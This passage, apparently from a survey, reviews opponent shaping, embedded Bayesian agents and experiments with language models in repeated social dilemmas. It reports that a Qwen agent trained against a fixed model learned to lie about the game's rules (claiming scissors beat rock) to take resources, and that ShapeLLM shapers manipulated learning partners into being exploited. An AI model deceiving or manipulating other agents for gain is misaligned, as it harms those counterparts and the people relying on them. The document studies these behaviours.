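Which partners are in the pool probably matters as much as how varied they are. If every fixed partner ignored the learner's actions, defection would be the best reply to all of them, even if their cooperation rates differed widely. The learner would then have nothing to infer and would not become open to influence. So the pool has to contain some partners who reward cooperation and others who don't. Weis and colleagues tested one such pool, which supplied half of all matches, and did not report how the result changes with the pool's size or composition.

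Another limitation is that every match lasts exactly 100 rounds. If the agents could keep count, cooperation could unravel by backward induction. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds are enough for their small networks, with 128 hidden units, to behave as if the game had no end. Larger networks might learn to defect near the end, as people gradually do in experiments with matches of known length.

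Weis and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models could learn to cooperate in the same way, because these models already learn in context and train on varied material. They did not test this. When Piche and colleagues trained language models by a naive method, the models ended in mutual defection even though they can learn in context. This fits the result without a pool and suggests that the ability to adapt is not enough for cooperation if training gives the agent no reason to use it.

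All of these experiments involve two players at a time. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended SHAPER to groups of three to five. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises each other player's by 2. A single SHAPER agent exploited its naive co-players in all the three-player games, but across the games the advantage of shaping over naive learning shrank as groups grew.

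In a prisoner's dilemma with several SHAPER agents, the group's total payoff was highest when about a third of the players used SHAPER. It fell once SHAPER agents were in the majority, because together they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. In games that reward cooperation only if most players take part, two SHAPER agents coordinated in groups of three but not in larger ones.

The agents of Meulemans and colleagues learned independently, whereas Souly and colleagues selected whole teams of SHAPER agents by their results. In both studies, training with naive learners gives forward-looking agents a reason to learn reciprocity, but these agents keep exploiting the naive learners after learning to cooperate with each other.

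## Agents that predict each other's predictions

When two LOLA learners interact, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner when predicting its next step. If each instead assumes that the other uses LOLA, both are then using a rule one level above LOLA, so both assumptions are wrong again. The same error recurs with each added level.

### Adding levels to LOLA

Second-order LOLA predicts the step of a LOLA partner, third-order LOLA predicts the step of a second-order partner, and so on. If *h*¹ₙ and *h*²ₙ are the two players' updates at level *n*, your update at the next level is

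*h*¹ₙ₊₁ = α ∇₁*V*¹(θ¹, θ² + *h*²ₙ),

where α is the step size. Level 0 is naive learning and level 1 is LOLA.

The original LOLA experiments tested second-order LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients. The table gives the results in the running payoffs, with your payoff first.

| | Naive partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| **You use LOLA** | 0.72, 0.46 | 0.96, 0.96 |
| **You use second-order LOLA** | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.83, 0.86 |

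Second-order LOLA assumes that its partner is a LOLA learner. It earns less than plain LOLA when the partner is a naive learner and this assumption is false. Against a LOLA partner the assumption is correct, but both players still earn less than two LOLA learners do (−1.17 and −1.14 on the original scale, against −1.04 each). Correctly predicting a partner's next update is therefore not enough to raise a learner's payoff. The experiment did not pair two second-order learners.

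In the tandem bicycle example, two riders pedal in opposite directions with forces *x* and *y*. As both riders add levels, the recursion with a step size of 0.1 gives these resting points.

| Each rider assumes the other is | *x* + *y* | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Not changing | 1 | 0 |
| A naive learner | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| A LOLA learner | 1.12 | 0.14 |
| A second-order LOLA learner | 1.19 | 0.23 |
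| A third-order LOLA learner | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| The limit of all levels | 1.17 | 0.20 |

(The LOLA figure is slightly below the 4/3 that LOLA's usual linear approximation gives.) Each level overcorrects for the one before, by less each time, until the two riders' assumptions agree. The levels settle this way only for step sizes below 3/8. Willi and colleagues proved that they never settle with a step size of 1. With that step size, starting from *x* + *y* = 1, a naive rider would not change its force, a LOLA rider would add 4, and riders at the next two levels would add 12 and 28.

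### Update rules that fit each other

COLA, or Consistent LOLA, skips the levels and looks directly for a pair of update rules that predict each other correctly. If *f*¹ and *f*² are the two players' updates, both of which depend on both players' current parameters, the rules are consistent when

*f*¹ = α ∇₁*V*¹(θ¹, θ² + *f*²) and *f*² = α ∇₂*V*²(θ¹ + *f*¹, θ²)

for every pair of strategies. Each player then takes the best small step given the step that the other will really take, including how that step depends on its own strategy.

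Willi and colleagues trained two neural networks to produce the updates. They drew random pairs of strategies, measured the gap between the two sides of each equation, and adjusted the networks to shrink it. This training requires only second derivatives, whereas each extra level of LOLA requires a higher-order derivative. They then used the finished networks to train players in the game.

COLA found consistent rules in the tandem game even at a step size of 1. It also did better than LOLA in a version of the ultimatum game in which one player offers to split $10 either equally or 8 to 2, and the other can reject the unequal split. With a large assumed step, only COLA reliably reached the equal split.

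In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, COLA learners with an assumed step of 1 played a noisy version of tit-for-tat and came close to the highest total payoff. With an assumed step of 0.03, they defected, as did learners using the other methods. The gap between the two sides of the equations stayed larger in this game than in the others, so the cooperating learners were only roughly consistent.

The riders still push too hard when their rules are consistent. In the last row of the table, each rider correctly expects the other to ease off by about 0.15 for every extra unit of force, so each still gains by pushing, and both lose 0.2. A second rule also satisfies the equations, but under it the other rider would ease off by almost 7 units for every extra unit. So even if you know that your partner's rule is consistent with some version of yours, you can't tell which rule it uses, although separate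 training runs of COLA usually found similar ones.

A player could also learn how to learn, then learn how to do that, and so on. Schipper points out that any rule ending this regress would have to be a best reply to itself, so his impossibility result applies here too.

### Bayesian players and the grain of truth

COLA learners need to know each other's payoffs and parameters, but an older approach from game theory requires neither. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who know their own payoffs and start with beliefs about which strategy their partner will use for the whole repeated game. A strategy can include learning from past play, so the model doesn't need separate levels of prediction about predictions. Each player chooses a best reply to its beliefs and revises them by Bayes' rule after every round. Since the reply covers the whole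 game, it includes teaching the partner whenever the player expects that to be worthwhile.

Suppose each player gives some probability, however small, to the strategy its partner actually uses, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players then come to predict future play accurately, and that their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

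Even a very small grain of truth can be enough for one agent to learn to predict another. Suppose Alice gives a probability of one in a million to the theory that Bob plays tit-for-tat, and the remaining probability to the theory that he tosses a coin every round. If he does play tit-for-tat, each of his moves has probability 1 under the first theory and 1/2 under the second, so the odds in favor of tit-for-tat double every round. The two theories are about equally likely after 20 rounds, and tit-for-tat is about a thousand times more likely after 30.

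The equilibrium need not be cooperative. Suppose Alice and Bob each believe that the other plays grim trigger with probability *x* and otherwise always defects, and the discount factor is 0.9. Grim trigger is then worthwhile if *x* is above 1/9. If both start with *x* = 0.2, they play grim trigger and cooperate in every round. With *x* = 0.1, both defect in the first round, and each concludes that the other will always defect. In both cases the beliefs contain a grain of truth and the players end up predicting each other perfectly.

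### Why the grain is hard to have

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found a conflict between predicting well and playing best replies. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are varied enough, each chooses a strategy that the other had ruled out.

Nachbar's 1996 working paper uses games such as matching pennies to explain the conflict. Alice wins if the two coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose each player takes seriously every strategy that a computer program below some level of complexity can carry out. Alice's best reply can be deterministic, because if a random strategy is best, so is every deterministic strategy it mixes. If hers were simple enough for Bob to take seriously, there would be an equally simple strategy that always plays the opposite of her next move. Alice takes that strategy seriously too, so if Bob used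 it, she would learn to predict it and stop losing. But it beats her strategy in every round, so her best reply must be too complex for Bob to have considered.

The example with grim trigger avoids this conflict because Alice and Bob each consider only two strategies, which happen to include the other's best reply. Nachbar objects to such beliefs because they require the players to be well coordinated before they start to learn. In his view, beliefs should at least be neutral, so that a player who takes one strategy seriously also considers trivial variants of it, such as the same strategy with two actions swapped.

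The 1997 theorem applies to games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy and the players are impatient enough. In matching pennies and some other games, it holds at any level of patience. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2005) proves that a similar conflict arises in a large class of repeated games.

### An oracle for programs that use it

Adding the missing strategy to Bob's beliefs doesn't solve the problem, because it can change his best reply to one that Alice has ruled out. Adding that reply to her beliefs can then change hers. The players need a set of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

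*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that an ideal agent with beliefs over all computable environments is not itself computable, so two such agents fall outside each other's beliefs. Computer scientists study such problems with oracles, imaginary devices that solve problems no program can. An ordinary oracle only covers programs that don't use it, so agents that use the oracle would still fall outside each other's beliefs.

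Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that an oracle can also answer questions about programs that consult that same oracle. You give this reflective oracle a program and a number *q*, and it tells you whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above *q*. If the probability is exactly *q*, it may answer at random.

This exception prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 half of the time, so the random answer is allowed. Similarly, two players who toss coins in matching pennies can predict each other's probabilities without being able to exploit them. Randomness is probably also how the construction avoids Nachbar's conflict, since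 his conditions require that players who consider a random strategy also consider some deterministic version of it.

In 2016, Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a set of environments that includes other ideal agents with beliefs over the same set. This shows that players with very broad beliefs can have a grain of truth. The construction doesn't provide a way to build such players, because no computer can run a reflective oracle. A program can approximate some of these oracles increasingly well, but it can't determine when an answer is final.

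### Agents that predict their own actions

Kalai and Lehrer's players have beliefs about their partners but not about themselves. Meulemans and colleagues study "embedded agents", which treat themselves as part of the world they predict. Each hypothesis an agent considers describes a whole "universe", including the agent's own strategy and everyone else's. This framework inspired PPI, the method Weis and colleagues used to train agents to cooperate.

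An embedded agent learns from its own moves as well as its partner's. If Alice thinks that Bob may be built the way she is, her decision to cooperate is evidence that he will too. Agents can resemble each other because they have a common origin, as two copies of one AI model do, or because they have found the same solution to the same problem.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best reply according to its own beliefs, including what it believes each of its possible actions would reveal about the others. Those beliefs must also match what actually happens. Meulemans and colleagues proved that agents in an infinitely repeated game come close to such an equilibrium if they meet the following conditions:

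- Their beliefs contain a grain of truth about the behaviour of all the players, themselves included.
- They give every possible history some probability, so that they can work out what an action would reveal even if they never take it.
- They see all actions, know their own payoffs, and compute exact best replies.

If all the agents also start with the same beliefs, their play comes close to an embedded equilibrium, in which the players agree on what any deviation would imply. Meulemans and colleagues also constructed an alternative to the reflective oracle, a universal predictor that can supply the grain of truth for embedded agents, but the predictor, like the oracle, is a theoretical ideal.

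To find an exact best reply, an agent must plan over an endless future. A simpler agent can predict its own later actions and optimise only its current one. Once it learns to predict that it will optimise its next action in the same way, it is in effect planning two steps ahead, then three, and so on. The proof that this leads to full planning needs a further condition, and the researchers showed that this condition fails for the broadest kind of beliefs they consider. An agent that deliberately increases how far ahead it plans over time doesn't need the condition.

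### Influence and similarity

These agents can have two reasons to cooperate. The first is influence, where an agent's action changes what its partner does later. This is the reason behind reciprocity and opponent shaping. In the running game, it makes cooperation worthwhile when γ*d* is above 1/2, where *d* is the partner's response difference.

The second is similarity, where your action is evidence of what your partner is doing at the same moment. Suppose you think your partner's probability of cooperating is higher by *e* given that you cooperate than given that you defect. You then expect 2*e* − 1 more from cooperating than from defecting, so cooperation looks better when *e* is above 1/2. This condition has the same form as the one for influence, but without the discount factor, because the benefit is immediate.

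A one-shot game between twins isolates the second reason. Alice plays the running game once against an exact copy of herself, and she knows her opponent is a copy. There is no later round and neither twin sees the other's move, so *d* has no effect. A copy in the same situation does what she does, so *e* is 1. Alice can therefore expect a payoff of 1 if she cooperates and 0 if she defects. Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium here, although the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

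Agents don't have to know that they are twins. Meulemans and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0, in which two identical agents play round after round but care only about the present one. Each starts with a probability α that the other is a copy of itself, and otherwise thinks that the other's strategy is an independent random draw. If *m* is the share of these random strategies that would have defected in every round so far, the probability of facing a copy after a run of mutual defection is

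α / (α + (1 − α)*m*).

An agent cooperates once its probability of facing a copy passes 1/2. Suppose α is 0.1, and that half of the random strategies defect in the first round, a quarter in the first two, an eighth in the first three and a sixteenth in the first four. After three rounds of mutual defection, each agent thinks it is facing a copy with probability 0.47, and after four rounds with probability 0.64. Both cooperate from the fifth round on because they take their shared history of defection as evidence that they are alike.

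If Bob is instead a simple defector, Alice cooperates once, loses 1, and learns that he is not a copy. If too many of the random strategies defect forever, she never tries cooperating. When one in five does, she cooperates only if α is above 1/6.

Meulemans and colleagues defend a high α by appealing to simplicity. A world with two copies of one agent takes about half as long to describe as a world with two different agents of similar complexity, so an agent that favours simple explanations should expect copies. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but being alike in most respects is not enough, because a program identical to Alice's except for a final instruction to defect would exploit her in the one-shot game.

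### The causal objection

Similarity leads to cooperation only if agents choose the action that would be the best news about the world, as evidential decision theory recommends. Causal decision theory instead recommends the action with the best effects, which against a twin is to defect. Alice's choice has no effect on Bob's, and whatever he does, she gets 1 more by defecting. She would defect if she knew his move, so a causal theorist sees no reason for her to cooperate when she doesn't know it.

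Evidential decision theorists reply that this argument relies on outcomes that can't occur. Exact copies never make different moves, so Alice can't get 2 by defecting while Bob cooperates. Twins who reason evidentially get 1 each, and twins who reason causally get 0. Meulemans and colleagues also cite Ahmed, a philosopher who has constructed cases in which causal decision theory leads an agent to make inconsistent choices over time.

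A causal theorist can accept that cooperative twins earn more and still hold that each would have earned even more by defecting. On this view, an agent benefits from being the kind that cooperates, but that doesn't make cooperating the right choice when it can still do either. Under both theories, a developer who programs both twins should make them cooperate, because the developer's choice causes both moves.

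The convergence theorem assumes evidential reasoning, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Meulemans and colleagues chose it partly because it gives agents new ways to reach cooperation, and partly because current AI models predict using conditional probabilities, in which an agent's own action counts as evidence.

Experience may not settle the question either. In another of their examples, an agent with no beliefs about its own similarity to others thinks its partner may be copying its current move, so it cooperates to make the partner cooperate. The partner is actually a separate agent that reasons in the same way, but their moves always match, so nothing the agent sees contradicts its theory.

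Once both agents always cooperate, neither finds out what would have happened if it had defected. Each agent's belief that its partner would have defected too comes from its starting beliefs and whatever it saw before cooperation began. The problem is worse when agents also have to learn their payoffs. An agent may then believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, and so never make the change that would prove it wrong. Meulemans and colleagues proved that, in this setting, suitable beliefs can make any combination of deterministic strategies a subjective embedded equilibrium, however bad the result is for everyone.

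## How language-model agents behave in repeated dilemmas

A language model can play a repeated dilemma without being trained on it. A researcher describes the payoffs and the moves so far in a prompt, and the model replies with its next move. Most learners in earlier experiments started from random strategies, but a language model starts with what it learned from its training text about cooperation and game theory, and with habits from its later training as a helpful assistant. Researchers have tested models using prompts alone, and have also trained models further on the games.

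### Whether prompted models respond to the expected future

In an early test, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) ran tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 among 24 players, starting with two copies each of two language models and ten programmed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. After each of five phases, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. Before every move, the prompt gave the model the payoffs, the match history and the chance that the match would end after that round. The table shows how often the two stronger models cooperated.

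| Chance of ending after each round | Discount factor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, cooperating with a grim-trigger player is worthwhile at a discount factor of 1/2 or more, and with a tit-for-tat player at 2/3 or more. The first two conditions are above both thresholds and the third is below both. In the first two, grim trigger can be worthwhile even when most partners always defect. It is enough for one partner in 17 to use grim trigger at a discount factor of 0.9, or one in five at 0.75. Theory therefore allows a lot of cooperation in the first two conditions and none in the third, and Gemini's behavior followed this pattern.

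GPT-4o mini did not adjust in this way. It seems to have used much the same strategy throughout, and to have reached 96% cooperation because it had fewer occasions to retaliate. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, a match lasts 1⅓ rounds on average, so three quarters of all moves are opening moves. GPT-4o mini never defected first in this tournament. After a round in which it alone had cooperated, it cooperated again 17% of the time, about the same as in the longer matches (16% and 19%). Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the rise as a collapse into unconditional cooperation, but their figures on retaliation do not support this.

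The strategy did badly in short matches. GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase, while Gemini grew from two players to 16. The 96% figure is therefore based on only 194 decisions. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once.

The models also wrote a short reason for each move. When matches had a 25% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated 63% of the time if its reason mentioned how long the match might last, and 82% of the time if it didn't. With a 10% chance of ending, the two rates were almost the same. You would expect this pattern if the ending probability affected Gemini's moves, although a written reason may not be the cause of a choice.

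Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six newer or differently built models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. Their prisoner's dilemma adds 1 to each of the running payoffs. In a donation game with these payoffs, the average payoff across all players minus 1 equals the share of cooperative moves. On that basis, the models cooperated about 10% of the time in a single round. Most of this cooperation came from GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half of the time.

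When the same partners met repeatedly, cooperation rose to 86% at a continuation probability of 0.7, 77% at 0.8 and 84% at 0.9. The models responded strongly to the prospect of meeting again, but showed no consistent response to the expected length of the interaction. This is consistent with the theory, because all three probabilities are above both 1/2, the threshold for cooperation, and 2/3, where cooperation becomes risk dominant. A continuation probability of 0.3 would have been a harder test. In the earlier tournaments, Gemini's behavior changed sharply at a similarly low probability.

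Repetition did less to promote cooperation when partners changed. In another version, Tewolde and colleagues rematched the models after every round and showed each model its new partner's recent history. At a continuation probability of 0.8, cooperation was only 41%, and it fell to 36% when the models could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. In these versions, models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated with another model than with a partner that had no history. They reciprocated a partner's treatment of them much more reliably than its treatment of others.

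Repetition also helped less in groups, achieving only about a third of the possible gain from cooperating in a three-player public goods game, compared with 77% in the prisoner's dilemma. A player in a group cannot punish one defector without also harming the other player.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common. Cooperation rose to about 98% in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but disappeared in the single-round game. Selection for individual payoff therefore favoured cooperation when partners could reciprocate, just as it favoured the generous strategies that Stewart and Plotkin studied.

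### What models do when they know the last round

In Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 25 models from seven developers played prisoner's dilemmas and related games after reading that there would be ten rounds. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

GPT-5 Nano came close to the constant defection that backward induction predicts, cooperating less than 3% of the time in every round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% until the ninth, and never cooperated in the tenth. Kreps and his co-authors predicted this pattern for players who want others to think they are reciprocators. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last, far more often than people usually do.

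Affonso suggests that cooperation may be an end in itself for the Claude models. CoopEval gives some reason to doubt this, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same family, almost always defected in single-round games, where the incentives are the same as in a last round. The nine rounds before the last may therefore matter more than a general commitment to cooperate. The prompts also differed, since those in CoopEval told models to maximise their own points.

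The results also changed a great deal between model generations. Among the smaller OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. The newest models that Affonso tested, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already have successors, and it isn't safe to assume that these play the same way, given how much earlier generations differed.

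At the other extreme, some experiments give the models no information about when the game will end. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, rechecked a set of games they had published earlier, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which models could make promises. Every match lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts gave only the current round number. The models cooperated in about 89% to 95% of rounds, right up to the fifteenth.

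The first version of the paper compared this cooperation with the prediction of backward induction. The audit withdraws the comparison because the models did not know which round was the last.

The audit also found that a limit on reply length had caused some models to return empty answers, which the program silently replaced with fixed moves. This invalidated one model's published profile. A reported cooperation rate can therefore depend partly on how the software handles answers. The figures of 89% to 95% count only valid answers.

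The four designs therefore test different things.

| Study | What the prompt says about the end | Can selfish players cooperate in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | 10%, 25% or 75% chance after each round | Yes at 10% and 25%, no at 75% |
| Tewolde and colleagues | 10%, 20% or 30% chance after each round | Yes in all three |
| Affonso | Exactly ten rounds | No |
| Pechon-Elkins and Chun | Nothing | Depends on how long they expect to play |

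Only the first design varies the ending probability across the threshold. The second shows that repetition itself matters, and the third shows whether models stop cooperating when retaliation is no longer possible. The fourth shows how models play when they have to guess, so it can't show whether they respond to the expected future.

The different prompts may also explain some apparent contradictions. GPT-5.2 cooperated readily in CoopEval, where matches had no certain last round, while GPT-5 Nano defected from the start when told the match would last ten rounds. But these models differ greatly in size, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model.

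### How models respond to a partner's last move

Affonso reports how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected. The last column gives the response difference.

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Response difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.75 |
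| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.08 |

In the running game, a patient partner has a reason to cooperate if the difference is above 1/2. The first four models meet this condition easily and the last three don't. Llama cooperated slightly more after a defection, so a partner could gain by defecting.

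These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they are averages over many games and partners. Partners included programs that always cooperated and programs that always defected. A model that adapted to its partner's type over several rounds would show a large response difference in the average, even if the last move had no special influence on its choices. Affonso also tested the largest models only against fixed programs, with one trial for each combination of model, game and program.

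Payne and Alloui-Cros break down their tournament data by the model's own previous move. When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation and 3% after being exploited. Its partner's move mattered much less after rounds in which Gemini had defected. Gemini then cooperated 20% of the time if its partner had cooperated and 8% if its partner had also defected. This is closer to grim trigger than to tit-for-tat. The partner of such a model has a strong reason not to defect first, but little reason to try to restore cooperation.

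### Ordinary training makes models greedy

Ordinary reinforcement learning led language models to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Piche and colleagues also used it to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in two negotiation games, with each model playing against a copy of itself. In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls that they value differently, and each can see the other's values. In Trust-and-Split, the agents have to tell each other their values.

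In each round of Trust-and-Split, two players each privately receive rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1 point. Each player sends one message, then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the program divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Both players then see each other's hands and requests, so each can tell whether the other lied and respond in the next round.

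If both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other. If the player with the losing hand instead asks for none, it gives up 5 points and its partner gets 100 instead of 50. This makes the game much like a donation game in which the benefit is ten times the cost and chance decides who can give. Two players who always leave the coins to the winning hand average 50 points each per round, compared with 27.5 for two who always ask for all ten.

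Even with such a favourable ratio, ordinary training led every model to the greedy payoff, as it did in Split No-Comm. Some Qwen models earned more for a while, then fell back to it. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. Honest communication was not enough to produce cooperation, because the messages did not change what each player gained by asking for more.

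### Training models to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 7B with Advantage Alignment, which gives extra weight to actions that help a partner after good rounds and harm it after bad ones. For comparison, they trained a third kind of agent on the sum of both players' rewards. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split over eight training runs.

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
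|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint reward | Joint reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Joint reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the joint reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but greedy agents exploited them badly. Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the gains from cooperation but lost very little to greedy partners. They also took somewhat more than their share from the joint-reward agents.

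Results in the other games were similar. In Split No-Comm, Advantage Alignment pairs averaged 110 points, about 86% of the maximum, while greedy pairs averaged 82.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection 1, pairs averaged 2.96 over three runs. Pairs trained without the extra term in the update averaged 1.

Two of the eight runs on Trust-and-Split ended at the greedy payoff, so the other six must have averaged about 46 points. Two runs also failed in Split No-Comm, and one was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma. The unsuccessful runs eventually produced degraded language and often broke the required answer format. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down in this way. So far, the success is limited to one family of models, though they did not adjust the settings for Olmo.

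Training partners also mattered. In half of the training games, an agent played an earlier version of itself. Without these older partners, pairs in Split No-Comm fell back to the greedy payoff. Agents trained with older partners but without the Advantage Alignment term still became greedy. Weis and colleagues, by contrast, got cooperation from ordinary updates by mixing in partners with random fixed strategies. Earlier versions of an agent that is becoming greedy vary much less than random strategies do, and few of them reward cooperation.

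A harder test is whether a new learner can exploit a fixed agent. Piche and colleagues first trained a Qwen agent by the ordinary method against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model whose weights stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to earn more at the larger one's expense. It sometimes misstated the rules, for example by insisting that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. The larger model, which used little reasoning, accepted this. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, exploitation began after about 150 steps.

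The new learner found no such advantage against fixed Advantage Alignment agents and learned to cooperate. This is the best evidence from language models that a learned strategy can change a selfish partner's incentives. However, the result covers only one kind of learner, and another kind might still find a weakness.

### One model steering another's learning

An Advantage Alignment agent's strategy is already fixed when it meets a new learner. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* instead trains a model to influence its partner while the partner is still learning. The method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and each answered with a single word or letter, so they could influence each other only through their moves.

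Agents trained in series of five matches, each 20 rounds long. The naive partner updated its weights after every match to raise its own payoff. The shaper updated only after the fifth match, to raise its total payoff over the whole series. The shaper's prompt contained the last pair of moves and a running count of the four outcomes since the series began, which gave it information about how its partner's behaviour was changing. After training, each pair played 100 more matches.

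| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so the shaper was defecting in nearly every round while its partner cooperated. The partner earned far less than the 1 per round it could have secured by always defecting. As with DUOS, the shaper achieved this by changing its behaviour as its partner learned. It first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a time, which kept the partner cooperating, and finally cut it further.

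Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt, where hunting a stag together brings the highest reward but hunting a hare alone is safer. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hares, but every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stags. Hunting stags together is best for both players, so the shaper had nothing to gain by exploiting its partner.

The last row needs more caution because the researchers raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, above the 4 it would get by exploiting its partner. The shaper therefore no longer faced a dilemma, but its partner still did, and the shaper taught it to cooperate. This shows that a model that gains most from mutual cooperation can get a selfish learner to cooperate. With the ordinary payoffs, the same method produced exploitation.

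To check whether the running count alone explained the shaper's advantage, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current match. Both learners still ended up defecting. But the shaper's count also covered earlier matches, so the check doesn't show whether that longer count would have been enough on its own. The experiments also don't show what happens when two shapers meet, or whether larger models that can talk to each other are easier or harder to influence.

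### Remembered theory, disguised labels and habits

Language models train on many books and articles about the prisoner's dilemma, and many of these recommend tit-for-tat. A model that reciprocates may be following this advice instead of working out its incentives. Payne and Alloui-Cros, whose prompts used the usual letters C and D, argue that memorised answers are of little use when the ending is uncertain and the opponents are unfamiliar. But the same books and articles explain that cooperation depends on the chance of meeting again. A model could apply that rule to the probability in its prompt, and their tournament results can't show whether it did this or reasoned from scratch.

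Other researchers disguised the game by relabelling its actions. Tewolde and colleagues used anonymous tags, Affonso used random pairs of letters, and Piche and colleagues used A and B. This hides the name of the game but not its payoffs, which a model may still recognise. In CoopEval, the prompts avoided the usual names, but the reasons models gave most often still concerned their own payoffs and equilibrium play.

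Testing whether a remembered rule carries over to a less familiar game is more revealing. Piche and colleagues prompted an untrained Qwen model to play tit-for-tat and explained what cooperating and defecting meant in each game. The model behaved much like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the two negotiation games. The prompt was not enough for it to apply the rule when it also had to work out who valued the items more and whether the partner had cheated.

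Disguised labels can themselves affect how often a model cooperates. In the ShapeLLM study, an untrained partner initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time depending on the pair of labels, even though the payoffs were the same. An experiment with only one pair may therefore partly measure a preference for a particular letter. Affonso's random labels reduce this risk. The wording of the whole prompt can also matter. In a bluffing game in the audit by Pechon-Elkins and Chun, a new description raised GPT-4o mini's rate of bluffing from 8% to at least 65% but left Claude Haiku's almost unchanged.

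Some cooperation probably comes from habits that models acquired before playing the games. This would explain why GPT-4o mini kept opening with cooperation even when the match would probably end immediately, and why models from the same developer often behave alike. Affonso attributes the differences between developers mainly to how they train their models, but comparing finished models can't identify the cause. In Piche and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on the games eliminated these habits.

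Agents that cooperate habitually are not necessarily reciprocating. When two models cooperate in nearly every round, as in the audit, their cooperation rate gives little information about what either would do after a defection. The agents trained on a joint reward, for example, cooperated with each other in almost every round, yet a greedy partner nearly doubled its points by exploiting them.

An agent can also reciprocate without looking ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection, but it often cooperated in the last round, when its partner could no longer respond. Gemini 3 Pro also reciprocated, but it stopped cooperating when no later rounds remained. Both gave their partners a reason to cooperate in earlier rounds, and that reason depends only on how they respond to a partner's moves. Researchers could measure this response directly by forcing a single defection, as they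 already do with pricing algorithms.
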